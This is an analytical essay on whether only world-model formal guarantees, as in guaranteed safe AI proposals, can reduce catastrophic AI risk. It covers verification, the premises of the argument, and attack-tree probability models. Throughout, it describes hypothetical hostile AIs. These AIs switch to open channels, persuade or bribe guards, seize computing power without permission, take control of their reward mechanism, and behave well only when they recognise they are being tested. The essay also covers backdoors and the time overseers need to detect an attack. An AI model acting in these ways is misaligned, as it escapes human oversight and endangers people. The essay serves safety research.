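# The argument that only world-model guarantees on general AI reduce catastrophic risk

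## What a formal guarantee is and what it can be attached to

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system behaves as a written specification requires. Engineers apply it to software and hardware whose failure would be expensive or deadly, such as aircraft controllers, medical devices and processor chips. A proof covers every input the specification mentions, not just the ones someone tested. In recent years, some AI researchers have proposed extending the method from ordinary programs to AI systems, and from what a system computes to what it causes in the world.

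Some advocates go further and think that proving individual parts of a computer system correct does little against an AI more capable than people, because such an AI can act through anything that has not been proven correct. On this view, catastrophic risk falls only if every output of a general AI is first checked against a formal model of the world and a formal statement of what counts as safe. This report calls this view the maximalist argument, a descriptive label that its holders do not seem to use. A general AI is a system that can work across an open-ended range of tasks, unlike a chess program. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of whole societies or worse. The gravest cases considered in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) are human extinction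 and the permanent disempowerment of humanity.

### A proof about a small program

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in prover. Its introductory guide starts with a program called Abs, which takes a whole number x and returns a whole number y. If x is negative, y is −x. Otherwise, y is x. The programmer adds a one-line specification, a postcondition requiring that y be at least 0. Dafny then has to prove that the postcondition holds for every whole number. There are infinitely many, but the proof needs only two cases. If x is negative, the program returns −x, which is positive. If x is not negative, the program returns x itself, which is at least 0.

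The proof doesn't show that the program computes the absolute value, because a program that ignores its input and always returns 0 meets the same postcondition. To specify the absolute value fully, the programmer must add that y equals either x or −x. According to the guide, verification shifts the burden from writing bug-free code to writing bug-free specifications, which is often easier because specifications are shorter.

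Proofs also depend on conditions that somebody else must meet. In another of the guide's examples, a program takes x and y and returns x + y and x − y, and the programmer claims that the first result is larger than x and the second smaller. Dafny reports an error because the claim is false if y is zero or negative. The programmer fixes this by adding a precondition that y is positive. Dafny can then prove the claim, but anyone who calls the program has to prove that the y they supply is positive.

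The proof about Abs also assumes a particular kind of arithmetic. Dafny's integers have no upper or lower limit, while a standard Java integer occupies 32 bits and runs from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so the lowest value has no positive counterpart. OpenJDK's *add Math.absExact*, a proposal for a safer Java function, points out that Java's ordinary absolute-value function returns that lowest value unchanged, as a negative number. The proof remains valid, but it applies to Dafny's unlimited integers, which the Java program does not use.

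A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or assumption or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. Finding a proof can be very hard, but a small program called a proof checker can check it mechanically. *What is the kernel?*, an explanation of the checker in the proof assistant Lean, cites the de Bruijn criterion, a design rule that allows the search for a proof to be arbitrarily complicated as long as it ends in a complete proof written in a small formal language. Bugs in the search then waste time, but they cannot make a correct checker accept a false theorem. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for a checker.

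This asymmetry explains much of the appeal of proof for AI safety, because an untrusted AI can search for the proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberately deceptive ones. For high-risk cases, which include unaligned AI, it advises writing the theorem statement in a trusted environment, building the proposed proof inside a sandbox, and checking the result outside it, with an independently written checker as well as Lean's own if possible. Even then, users must trust that the logic is consistent, that the sandbox and the comparison tool work, and that no single bug affects all the checkers. The statement must also mean what its human author believes it means, which a proof checker cannot test.

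### Two kinds of theorem

A component guarantee is a proof about one bounded artefact. Its general form is:

For every x in X: if Pre(x) holds, then Post(x, P(x)) holds.

P is the program, X is the set of its possible inputs, x is any one of those inputs, and P(x) is the program's output for x. Pre is the precondition on inputs, and Post is the relation that the specification requires between input and output. For Abs, X is the whole numbers, Pre is always true, and Post is the requirement that the output be at least 0 and equal to x or −x. The correctness theorem for an operating-system kernel such as seL4 is much longer but has the same form. Nothing in the formula refers to people, money, cells or weather.

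A world-model guarantee has a different form:

For every w in M: Pr_w(H within T | u) ≤ ε.

Here u is an output of the AI, such as a piece of code, the design of a molecule or a plan for running a power grid. Each w is a hypothesis about how the world would respond to u, with a probability for every course of events. M is the set of hypotheses that the modellers are unwilling to rule out. H is the harm, T is the period over which it counts, and ε (epsilon) is the highest probability of harm that society will tolerate. Pr_w(H within T | u) is the probability, if w is right, that H happens within T once u takes effect.

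The words "for every" make this a worst-case standard. Suppose that M holds three hypotheses about how a new molecule breaks down in rivers, on which the probability of mass poisoning within ten years is 1 in a million, 3 in a million and 2 in a thousand. If ε is 1 in 100,000, the molecule fails because of the third hypothesis alone. If the modellers had instead given that hypothesis a weight of 0.1 per cent, split the rest evenly between the other two and averaged, they would have got about 4 in a million, and the molecule would have passed. Averaging is right when the modellers can defend the weights. M is meant for cases where they can't because nobody can assign probabilities to the hypotheses, which economists call Knightian uncertainty.

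Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish the two theorems by whether they concern input-output relations or input-outcome relations. Without a world model, an engineer can verify only input-output relations. The boundary is less clear than the formulas make it look. One of the paper's examples is an AI that translates programs from C into Rust. Its specification is that the two programs do the same thing and that the new one is free of certain classes of security flaw. Its world model consists of the permitted inputs and a description of what an attacker can do, so the result is very nearly a component guarantee. Another example is an AI that screens orders for synthetic DNA, for which the world model must relate molecular structure to disease. How much M has to describe about the world is thus a matter of degree, and the maximalist argument needs an M that covers every route by which a general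 AI's outputs could do serious harm.

### World model, safety specification and verifier

The 2024 paper has seventeen authors. David Dalrymple, then at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), and Joar Skalse of Oxford led the drafting. The other core authors were Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark, Sanjit Seshia, Steve Omohundro and Christian Szegedy. Several of the group had already published their own programmes, and Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Dalrymple discovered at the Bletchley summit on AI safety how similar theirs were. The paper names this family of approaches guaranteed safe AI, gives it a common structure, and argues that the approach is necessary.

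A formal guarantee has three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI affects the world, including uncertainty. A safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof, or some comparable quantitative assurance, that the AI or its output meets the specification relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the specification should encode society's tolerance for risk, ideally settled by collective deliberation, and that the world model should cover all future effects that bear on the specification. The guarantee does not depend on how the AI was built, and the AI may remain a black box.

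An appendix to the paper defines this formally. A policy π turns the AI's history of observations and actions into probabilities for its next action. A world model m takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. A specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model. A verifier V computes or estimates that number, and may return a range. The system counts as guaranteed safe if V's output for (π, m) falls in a permissible set.

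The world-model guarantee above is a special case in which π is the policy of carrying out u, and ψ is the highest probability of H within T that m allows. Choosing one distribution from m's set at every step gives one hypothesis w, and M is the set of all hypotheses that can be formed this way. The permissible answers are those that lie wholly between 0 and ε.

To specify H for general-purpose AI, Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition of harm based on causal models, which are sets of equations that determine what would have happened if some event had gone differently. Each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and the context sets a default utility, roughly what a person could normally expect. An event causes harm if its outcome falls below the default and some alternative event would have led to a better one. Suppose a patient's default is 0.8 and a drug leaves her at 0.3. The drug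 harmed her if she would have been at 0.9 without it, but not if she would have been at 0.2. Dalrymple and colleagues call this definition a starting point and concede that applying it in a complex world model would be a challenge, "to put it mildly".

### Soundness and overapproximation

No model of the world is exact, so it matters which kind of inexactness a proof can tolerate. Logicians call a model sound if everything that follows from it is true, and complete if everything true follows from it. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence of the framework, relies on soundness and illustrates it with a model whose only claim about a system's temperature is that it stays below 50. That claim is true whether the temperature is 20 or 49. A model that put the temperature at exactly 21.3 would be more informative but usually wrong.

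If a model shows that the temperature stays below 50, engineers can prove that heat will not destroy a part that fails at 60. They cannot prove the same for a part that fails at 40, even if the real system never gets warmer than 25. An incomplete model therefore leads engineers to reject safe designs, while an unsound one can lead them to approve dangerous ones.

A sound overapproximation is a model that allows everything that can really happen, and possibly more. In symbols, if R is the set of ways the real world might behave, the model's set M must contain all of R. A bound proved for every member of M therefore holds in reality, even if nobody knows which member of R is the true one. But M may be so wide that no useful output passes verification. The claim that M contains R has to come from science and measurement, because the verifier does not prove it.

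Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could write a model of people that is both accurate and readable, so they suggest applying the technique to human behaviour. The model would list a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier would check the specification against all of them. For instance, a proof about a self-driving car could assume only that pedestrians cannot run faster than a certain speed, without predicting where they will go.

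A model can also be very good without being sound in this sense. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in simulation, where the hardest thing to represent was the contact between the bat's soft rubber and the ball. Three extra simulated springs approximated this contact closely enough for the robot to beat most human players. But the approximation has no certified bound on its error, as *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* acknowledges, so it could not support a proof as it stands.

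### Levels of rigour

The 2024 paper grades each of the three parts on its own scale, by how much safety the part would give if it worked. The scales have different lengths, so the same number on two scales does not mean equal rigour.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
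| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges follow their intuitions | Ad hoc testing |
| 2 | Machine-learned source of causal models, tested against models from science | Plain language that a black-box AI interprets | Standard test suite |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few tractable properties | Test templates with random contents |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly abstract from physical law | Logic at the top, neural networks for some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failure |
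| 5 | None; the specification covers all possible worlds | AI-written parts that humans have audited | The same search, guided by the AI's internal states |
| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would reach every input given unlimited time |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | Level 7, with a bound on what a finite run has missed |
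| 9 | – | – | Sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

A single system may combine models at different levels. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers might model a sensor at level 5, but that nobody can model social phenomena that way. Where an AI deals directly with human users, the world economy or fragile ecosystems, they expect that hand-built models may not be accurate enough and that the models will have to come from machine learning. In most of their proposals, such learned models are at level 2 or 3, and reach level 4 only if they pass further checks.

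For the verifier, they set the bar for strong guarantees at level 8. Their definition of guaranteed safe AI is looser than that, because it also admits estimates that only converge on the right answer as computing time grows. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* distinguishes such estimates from sound bounds. A sound bound supports a statement such as "there is at most a 1 per cent chance that this subsystem exceeds 15°C while it operates". A convergence proof shows only that the estimate would become correct if the computation ran for long enough. The current estimate may also be 1 per cent, but it may be wrong because the computation has not yet found the ways the system fails. The inequality with ε requires a sound bound, which means level 9 or above, so a system can meet the 2024 definition of guaranteed safe AI and still lack the kind of theorem the maximalist argument depends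 on.

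## The argument, premise by premise

The maximalist argument has seven premises, drawn from four texts published between 2022 and 2024. No single text contains all seven, so this version is a reconstruction.

1. A superintelligent system can cause catastrophe through many channels. A channel is any route by which an AI's activity can affect the world, such as software, persuasion, biology, hardware or other AIs.
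2. A component guarantee constrains only the channels that run through that component.
3. A capable system uses the channels left open.
4. Nobody can list all the channels and close them one by one.
5. All of the system's effects begin as outputs, so outputs are the one place to check, and checking them requires predicting their effects.
6. No other method gives comparable assurance.
7. People can apply the check to every AI that matters.

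The first four premises form a case against relying on component guarantees, and the other three support using a gate, which lets no output take effect until a verifier accepts it.

A small group of collaborators wrote the texts. Dalrymple wrote two of them alone, Tegmark and Omohundro wrote another, and all three worked on the 2024 paper.

### The Open Agency Architecture

*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, which Dalrymple posted as davidad in 2022, proposes a way to build an AI that would help end the "acute risk period" (roughly the years in which somebody might build an uncontrollable AI) without creating worse risks of its own. The proposal separates three jobs that a single trained network might otherwise do together: learning how the world works and what people want, planning, and acting.

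AI services propose formal models of the world, and people review them much as programmers review code. Some services look for events that the current model allows but would astonish a human. Others help people express their wishes in the model's terms and look for outcomes that satisfy the stated wishes but that people would hate. A training process then searches for policies that do well in the model, while a verified simulator generates pessimistic runs showing how each policy could go wrong. A bargaining procedure picks a policy that balances the stakeholders' interests, and the stakeholders decide collectively whether to deploy it.

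The plan depends on four hypotheses:

- AI can learn a world model that covers enough of the critical dynamics, and people can understand it as well as they understand existing science.
- People can identify features of the world's possible histories such that keeping all of them near zero makes human survival very likely, and this is achievable in practice.
- A formally verified checker can establish high-confidence bounds on how a trained policy performs in the model, and can do so soon enough to matter.
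- Designers can limit the period over which the AI optimises, so that it does not lock in the future.

If all four are true, davidad thought, the plan would work, and if one is false, people would find out before deployment. That makes the method sufficient, but the maximalist argument also needs it to be necessary, and he argued less strongly for that. In the post's questions and answers, he wrote that he would prefer a way to trust AIs as virtuous moral agents, but feared that such plans would not succeed before somebody built general AI. He described his own plan as a compromise, or for optimists a contingency plan, motivated by short timelines and too little theoretical progress. His version of premise 6 is therefore partly about timing, and faster progress on making AIs trustworthy would weaken it even if the mathematics stayed the same.

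### From many channels to one check

The claim that a superintelligence would have many channels has the clearest support. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) note that language models could already write code, prove theorems, design molecules, plan attacks, and deceive and manipulate people. They expect AGI eventually to surpass the best humans at each of these, and to be able to persuade, bribe or blackmail the people who guard dangerous facilities, so it could still gain access to a weapon under human control.

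Premise 2 nearly follows from the definition of a component guarantee. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the first thesis of the ARIA programme, notes that a specification of inputs and outputs can express some useful properties, such as adversarial robustness, which roughly means that small malicious changes to an input do not change the answer. But it cannot express "any physical kind of safety", he says. A proof may not even secure the component's own input-output channel. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have hacked formally verified systems through physical properties of the underlying hardware.

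However, premise 2 doesn't specify how many channels run through one component. A proven login system covers few of them, but a chip that runs only proven programs would cover every channel of any AI that needs such chips. This is why Omohundro strongly emphasizes provable hardware.

Premise 3 requires a motive as well as an ability. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that a powerful AGI will exploit any flaw if it is malicious or a malicious person controls it. Dalrymple and colleagues give two reasons why an AI might do harm that nobody intended. Its designers may specify a goal that differs from what they meant. Or they may specify the right goal and the AI may fail to adopt it, for example by taking control of its reward mechanism instead of doing what earns the reward. These are reasons to expect dangerous attempts, but they don't show that an AI blocked on one channel will do equally well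 on another. Its ability is a matter of degree and may differ between, say, persuasion and biology.

Premise 4, that nobody can list and close all the channels, has the weakest textual support. The closest passage in Dalrymple's thesis quotes the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who wrote that the complexity of the outside world is endless and that programmers should not try to build it in by hand. Dalrymple uses this to argue for a modelling language that AIs and experts can keep extending, not to argue directly against component guarantees.

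Tegmark and Omohundro come close to denying the premise, because they propose to list the dangerous channels and close them. They consider a scenario in which terrorists use AI to design a virus, have a laboratory make it, release it from drones and spread their message through social media. They write that provably safe infrastructure could stop such an attack "at every stage". The design AI would produce only designs that it could prove safe for humans. DNA synthesisers and drones would not operate without a proof, data-centre processors would run only certified programs, and chip plants would not sell processors without provable checks. Bots would need a proof of humanness before they could manipulate the media. Tegmark and Omohundro would secure nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories first, then the processors that run AGIs, the factories that make those processors and their supply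 chains.

The texts are much clearer on premise 5. Tegmark and Omohundro write that an AGI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions in the world. Dalrymple and colleagues compare their approach, guaranteed safe AI, with earlier proposals for "boxing" an AI, which restrict the kinds of channel it may use. In guaranteed safe AI, the verifier must approve every output, whatever its kind.

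The same paper explains why approval requires prediction. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm can depend in complicated ways on many facts about the world, so a formal check needs a very detailed world model. The designers could instead forbid advice that the AI believes to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a black box.

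Premises 4 and 5 are in tension. If nobody can list the channels when planning component guarantees, it is not obvious how anyone can cover them all in a world model. The model would have to bound the effects of channels it does not list. For example, a sound model that bounds a system's temperature below 50 degrees covers every way of heating the system, including ways nobody has thought of. It is much less clear whether anyone can find such bounds for persuasion or politics. Dalrymple asks for models of "all the causal pathways" to harm, but for task-specific deployments, such as balancing an electricity grid. He wants early applications to be in areas that scientists already understand and where small differences in starting conditions do not swamp the predictions. The maximalist argument needs the same coverage for a general AI, which goes far beyond what he set out to demonstrate.

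### The claim that no other method will do

Tegmark and Omohundro call provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI" in their paper's subtitle, and they word this claim differently in three other places. In the abstract, it is "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI". At the start of the section that argues for it, it is "likely the only way to avoid existential risk". In the summary, it "may be the only guaranteed solution to the control problem". The first and third of these are about guarantees, and are close to true by definition if a guarantee means a mathematical proof. The second is far stronger, because humanity might avoid a catastrophe without a guarantee.

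They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Even the largest computers have a finite number of states. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. A sufficiently powerful AGI may find that way, and if it is malicious, it will use it.

This is right for a computer taken alone. Given a full description of the machine, one could in principle work through every state it can reach and find either a proof or a violation. The conclusion does not follow for the world around the computer, because if safety cannot be proved from the axioms that describe the world, it fails in some model of those axioms, but the real world need not be that model. In the earlier temperature example, engineers could not prove that the part that fails at 40 degrees was safe,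 but no AGI can exploit a temperature that the system never reaches.

Tegmark and Omohundro accept that infrastructure could be provably safe even if no one has written down the proof. They object that people would then have to act on beliefs and evidence, both of which an adversary can manipulate. This is a good reason to want a written proof, but it concerns what people can know rather than how likely the catastrophe is.

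In the abstract of their 2024 paper, Dalrymple and colleagues also promise an argument for "the necessity of this approach", but they conclude only that the approach "may be necessary". Most of their case concerns the limits of testing. They recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail for months, yet users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. A model can also contain a planted backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without the trigger. Even a good test record is a reliable guide only while conditions stay the same. A self-driving car may cover a million miles safely, then become less safe as human drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them. A deceptive AI might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

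In his thesis, Dalrymple makes a similar case against evals, the standard tests that developers run on a model before release. An evaluator asks the model a finite set of questions, samples its answers, and approves it if the share of unsafe answers is low enough. But users can ask other questions or embed the model in programs that call it repeatedly, which creates far more situations than anyone can test. He would prefer a guarantee that holds for every one of an infinite set of plausible starting conditions.

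He concludes that current techniques bring "incremental benefits" but cannot ensure safety, "even in combination". He cites an experiment in which language models remained deceptive after safety training. The experiment is evidence that safety training can fail, but it is weak support for a claim about every combination of techniques. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), which announced the programme, makes the weaker claim that current techniques "can't be relied upon in isolation". Someone who accepts only this claim could still hope that several imperfect techniques together would be enough.

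Other supporters make a comparative claim. One wrote in *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture* that the agenda was "the most credible alternative to scaled transformers" (transformers are the kind of neural network behind today's language models). Even if that is true, other approaches could also work.

Dalrymple and colleagues note that guarantees might also come without a separate world model, if researchers extract an understandable policy from a black-box AI and prove safety properties of that policy directly. They suspect that this is often harder, because a good policy can be more complicated than the world it acts in. For example, the rules of chess are simpler than a policy for playing chess well. But they call this an empirical question. Tegmark and Omohundro prefer something close to this approach, since they expect most powerful deployed systems to be ordinary verified code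 and not neural networks. The two groups therefore claim that slightly different things are necessary, and premise 6 is easier to defend as a claim about proof in general than as one about world models.

### Every AI that matters

A gate on one laboratory's AI does not constrain an ungated AI elsewhere. Dalrymple and colleagues say that solving the technical problems is not enough if the solutions "are not globally implemented", and they leave the politics mostly to others. The texts contain two quite different ways to satisfy premise 7.

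Tegmark and Omohundro want to constrain every powerful AI. They note that when Meta gave academics access to a language model, its weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) leaked within a week. Anyone can run such a model, they add, on whatever hardware they can get. So they propose a global standard requiring all providers of sufficiently powerful hardware to ensure that it runs only programs that carry a proof of compliance.

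Dalrymple's plan does not require every AI to be gated at once. In the Open Agency Architecture, the verified AI helps end the period of danger. In the ARIA thesis, one eventual use of gated AI is to defend humanity against "rogue AIs" well enough to make the remaining risk acceptable. He argues that rival powers could rationally agree to wait for this defence if it took less than 15 years and gated AI meanwhile delivered more than 5 per cent of the economic value of unconstrained AI. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page reports that the programme has since shifted to tooling and cybersecurity.

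The two routes put different demands on the gate. A gated AI can be weak and still be safe if every powerful AI has to pass through it, but if gated AIs have to defend people against ungated ones, they must also be strong enough to win.

### Three conclusions of different strength

People can draw at least three conclusions from these premises. Let p₀ be the probability of catastrophe if nobody takes precautions, and pₘ the probability if society adopts some measure m. As before, ε is the maximum tolerated probability.

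- The modest conclusion is that only world-model guarantees justify high confidence that pₘ is below ε.
- The middle conclusion is that component guarantees reduce catastrophic risk little. If m is a set of verified components, pₘ is only slightly below p₀.
- The extreme conclusion is that nothing except a world-model guarantee reduces the risk at all. For every other measure, pₘ equals p₀.

| Conclusion | Premises it needs | How strong they must be |
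|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6; also 5 and 7 if the guarantees are to deliver the confidence | Premise 3 can be weak: the system *might* use an open channel |
| Middle | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Premise 3 must be strong: the system does nearly as much harm through the open channels as it would have done through all of them |
| Extreme | All seven | Premise 3 must hold without exception, and premise 6 must say that other methods have no effect, not just that they give less assurance |

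The middle conclusion does not need premise 6. Someone could think that verified components achieve little but that training AIs to be trustworthy achieves a great deal, and so have no reason to favour the gate.

The four texts support the modest conclusion and mostly reject the other two. Dalrymple and colleagues expect "quick partial successes" such as provable cybersecurity and remote kill switches, which would be useful even if the most ambitious plans fail. They recommend a portfolio of methods and several layers of defence. Tegmark and Omohundro call alignment training valuable but inadequate, and say that keeping malicious outsiders out of computers would help AI safety. Their phrase about the only way to avoid existential risk comes closest to the extreme conclusion, but these other statements contradict it.

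The middle conclusion is still tempting because it is often hard to see how a narrow project is relevant to superhuman AI. A proof that a voting system counts votes correctly does not stop anyone from using AI to design a bioweapon, or protect people from an AI that talks them out of their own goals with a persuasive but mistaken argument. One reply is that narrow projects are a first stage, since nobody can trust a hardware-enforced agreement if the hardware is easy to break into. This reply explains why the larger plan needs the narrow projects, but it does not show that they would reduce the risk much if the larger plan were never carried out.

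The extreme conclusion does not follow from the modest one, because a method can fall short of a standard and still reduce the risk. Suppose p₀ is 20 per cent, ε is 0.01 per cent, and some combination of testing and training lowers the risk to 12 per cent. Nobody should then be confident that the world is safe, but the risk has fallen by eight percentage points, which is an enormous gain if the catastrophe is human extinction.

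Bridges are another example. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, according to figures that Dalrymple and colleagues cite, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. A rule of thumb that cut the early collapses from 25 in every 100 bridges to 15 would not have justified much confidence in any particular bridge, but it would have kept ten more in every hundred standing.

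The inference would be valid with one more premise, that safety is all or nothing. If a superintelligence were certain to find and use any remaining flaw, removing only some flaws would not reduce the risk. Tegmark and Omohundro come close to this premise when they write that malicious AGIs are "very likely" to find the vulnerabilities in any system for which no safety proof exists. But "very likely" leaves some chance that they won't, and the claim covers only AGIs that are malicious or in malicious hands. A method that makes such AGIs rarer lowers the risk even if it removes no vulnerabilities.

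## Whether closing some channels lowers the risk when others stay open

The middle conclusion, that verified components reduce catastrophic risk only a little, holds only if an AI could do nearly as much harm through the channels left open as through all of them. This is the substitution argument. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) applies it to confining an AI. The AI might escape. If it can't, its owners might release it because their competitors have released theirs, because they believe it is safe, because they think confinement is wrong, or because they are desperate. Even if nobody releases it, people might follow its advice so routinely that it is in charge anyway. A proof that the AI cannot escape would rule out only the first of these routes.

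The same argument comes up in computer security. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, complained that people worried about the key length of an email encryption program when a spy could record the user's keystrokes. He compared longer keys to planting a huge stake in the ground and hoping the enemy runs into it, when a lower fence all the way round would do more good. Tegmark makes a similar point about AI in his talk *Provably Safe AI*, where he says that guardrails try to prevent harm but that "trying is not enough" against a superintelligent adversary.

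How much closing some channels lowers the risk when others stay open depends on how the channels relate to one another. Some simple calculations with invented probabilities help show why.

### Channels as alternatives

Suppose that an AI has five channels, and that each has a 10 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe over some period. Suppose also that the danger is accidental, so the AI isn't looking for ways to do harm, and that what happens in one channel doesn't affect the others. The chance that all five stay safe is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, so the risk of catastrophe is about 41 per cent. If engineers close four of the channels and leave the fifth unchanged, the risk falls to 10 per cent.

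Now suppose the AI is hostile and makes one attempt, by whichever channel gives it the best chance. The risk is 10 per cent, and it stays at 10 per cent if engineers close four channels, because the AI uses the fifth.

If pᵢ is the chance of catastrophe through channel i, and S is the set of channels still open, the two rules are:

Independent accidents: risk = 1 − ∏ (1 − pᵢ), multiplying over every i in S.

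One deliberate attempt: risk = the largest pᵢ in S.

| Channels closed | Risk from independent accidents | Risk from one attempt by the best channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 10% |
| 1 | 34% | 10% |
| 2 | 27% | 10% |
| 3 | 19% | 10% |
| 4 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% |

The right-hand column is the world as the maximalist argument pictures it, where all the work is wasted until someone closes the last channel. (The two columns shouldn't be compared with each other, since a deliberate attempt would presumably succeed more often than an accident would happen.)

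Both columns rest on assumptions that could easily fail. The accident column assumes that the channels fail independently. Reporting on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that most current models of AI risk assume independent parameters, which is "rarely justified". If a single cause, such as a badly specified goal, made all five channels go wrong together, the total risk would start at 10 per cent and stay there after four channels were closed. The risk from accidents with a common cause therefore behaves much like the risk from a hostile AI.

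The other column assumes that the five channels are equally good. Suppose instead that persuasion gives the AI a 30 per cent chance of success, the other four channels give it 10 per cent each, and it always picks its best option. Closing persuasion cuts the risk from 30 per cent to 10, while closing any one of the others leaves it at 30. Closing one channel can therefore help even against such an adversary, if it is the best channel, and the risk falls by the gap between the best and the second best. That gap would be small for a superintelligence that is superb at everything. But a less capable AI might be far better at software than at biology, and in a book chapter on the same theme Sotala notes that crucial capabilities could emerge anywhere on the path from today's narrow AI to superintelligence. The strong version of premise 3 is harder to believe for an AI with such uneven abilities.

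The benefit of closing channels also depends on how many attempts an AI can make. Security researchers have long distinguished attackers who try every available action until something works from attackers who pick the action most likely to succeed. The survey *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) traces this distinction to Yager, who thought the first kind unrealistic in most situations. An AI of the first kind that tries each of the five channels once has a 41 per cent chance of success, as in the accident column, and closing four channels reduces that to 10 per cent. But if it can retry the same channel with an independent 10 per cent chance each time, five attempts through the one open channel also give 41 per cent, so closing the other four has not lowered the risk. This is probably too pessimistic, because a second attempt often fails for the same reason as the first and every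 failure may alert somebody.

### Steps that every plan needs

So far, each channel has led from an AI's activity to a catastrophe in one step, but most plans would take several. Suppose an attack needs three steps in sequence, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, so the whole attack succeeds 12.5 per cent of the time. If a proof about some component cuts one step's chance to 5 per cent, the attack succeeds 1.25 per cent of the time. If the proof makes that step impossible, the attack fails, even though the other two steps are as easy as before.

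Attack trees put both patterns in one diagram, with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it branching out below. In Schneier's example, a thief can open a safe by picking the lock, cutting it open, learning the combination, or arranging for somebody to install the safe badly. These branches are joined by an OR, which means the goal is possible if any one of them is. One way to learn the combination is to eavesdrop, which requires the thief to listen in and also to get the owner to say the combination aloud. These steps are joined by an AND, which means eavesdropping is possible only if both steps are.

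*Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Budde and Stoelinga, 2021) defines the danger to a system as the probability of the most likely attack. An attack is a set of basic steps, and its probability is the product of the steps' probabilities. In one example, a thief wants somebody's PIN code. Stealing the notebook in which the victim wrote it down works 7 per cent of the time. The alternative is a two-step attack on encrypted transactions, whose steps have probabilities of 95 per cent and 1 per cent, so it works 0.95 per cent of the time. Locking the notebook away lowers the thief's best chance from 7 per cent to 0.95 per cent, but making the encryption unbreakable leaves it at 7 per cent.

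It follows from these definitions that the gain from making a step s impossible is:

gain(s) = (probability of the likeliest attack) − (probability of the likeliest attack that does not use s).

Blocking a step does not lower the risk if an equally good attack avoids that step, so the substitution argument is strong where one channel can replace another. The argument is weak where plans share a step, because blocking a step that every attack uses would remove all of the risk.

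Suppose that in the five-channel example every plan begins with the AI obtaining a large amount of computing power without permission, which works 50 per cent of the time, and that each channel then has its own second step, which works 20 per cent of the time. Each channel again gives a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. If engineers close four of the second steps, a hostile AI still has a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophe through the fifth. If they instead cut the success rate of the shared first step from 50 per cent to 5 per cent, the chance falls to 1 per cent for every channel, without closing any of them. Premise 2 is true in this example, but it is much less discouraging than it sounds, because all five channels depend on one component. Which real components play this role is an empirical question, though computing hardware is the obvious candidate.

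To close a step, engineers have to close every way of carrying it out. Suppose that a proof makes it impossible to break into a data centre over the network, but that the AI has a 20 per cent chance of talking an employee into letting it in. The three-step attack then succeeds 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 5 per cent of the time, which is less than half the original figure but still well above zero. The substitution argument therefore also applies within each step, and persuasion is especially hard to deal with because it can replace so many technical steps. Schneier marks only two ways into the safe as possible in his tree, and one of them is bribing the owner.

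### Cost, delay and detection

An attacker who has to switch to another channel may have to pay more. In another version of the safe example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe the person who knows the combination, which costs $20,000. Schneier imagines paying that person enough to raise the price of a bribe to $80,000. The cheapest attack then costs $60,000, presumably the price of hiring thugs to threaten that person. That is three times the original cost, so a safe holding $50,000 is no longer worth opening.

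An AI would also have limited money and computing time, and could safely arouse only so much suspicion. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) even allows that people might deter a superintelligence that is able to take over the world, by convincing it that doing so is against its interests. It is doubtful how well this would work, because an AI that expects to gain control of everything could accept much more effort and risk than a thief who stands to gain the contents of one safe. Making an attack require more resources is more likely to stop an AI that lacks them than one that has them and must decide whether the attack is worthwhile.

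Slowing an attack lowers the risk mainly because it gives people more time to notice it. *Quantitative Questions on Attack-Defense Trees* (2012) describes attack trees extended with nodes for the defender's measures, which analysts can use to ask how long it takes to detect an attack. Suppose overseers have a 2 per cent chance each day of spotting an attack and stopping it. An attack that takes 10 days escapes notice 82 per cent of the time, and one that takes 100 days only 13 per cent. If each would otherwise have a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance of detection lowers that to 8.2 per cent for the fast attack and 1.3 per cent for the slow one. Closing every fast channel and leaving a slow one open would therefore remove more than four-fifths of the risk.

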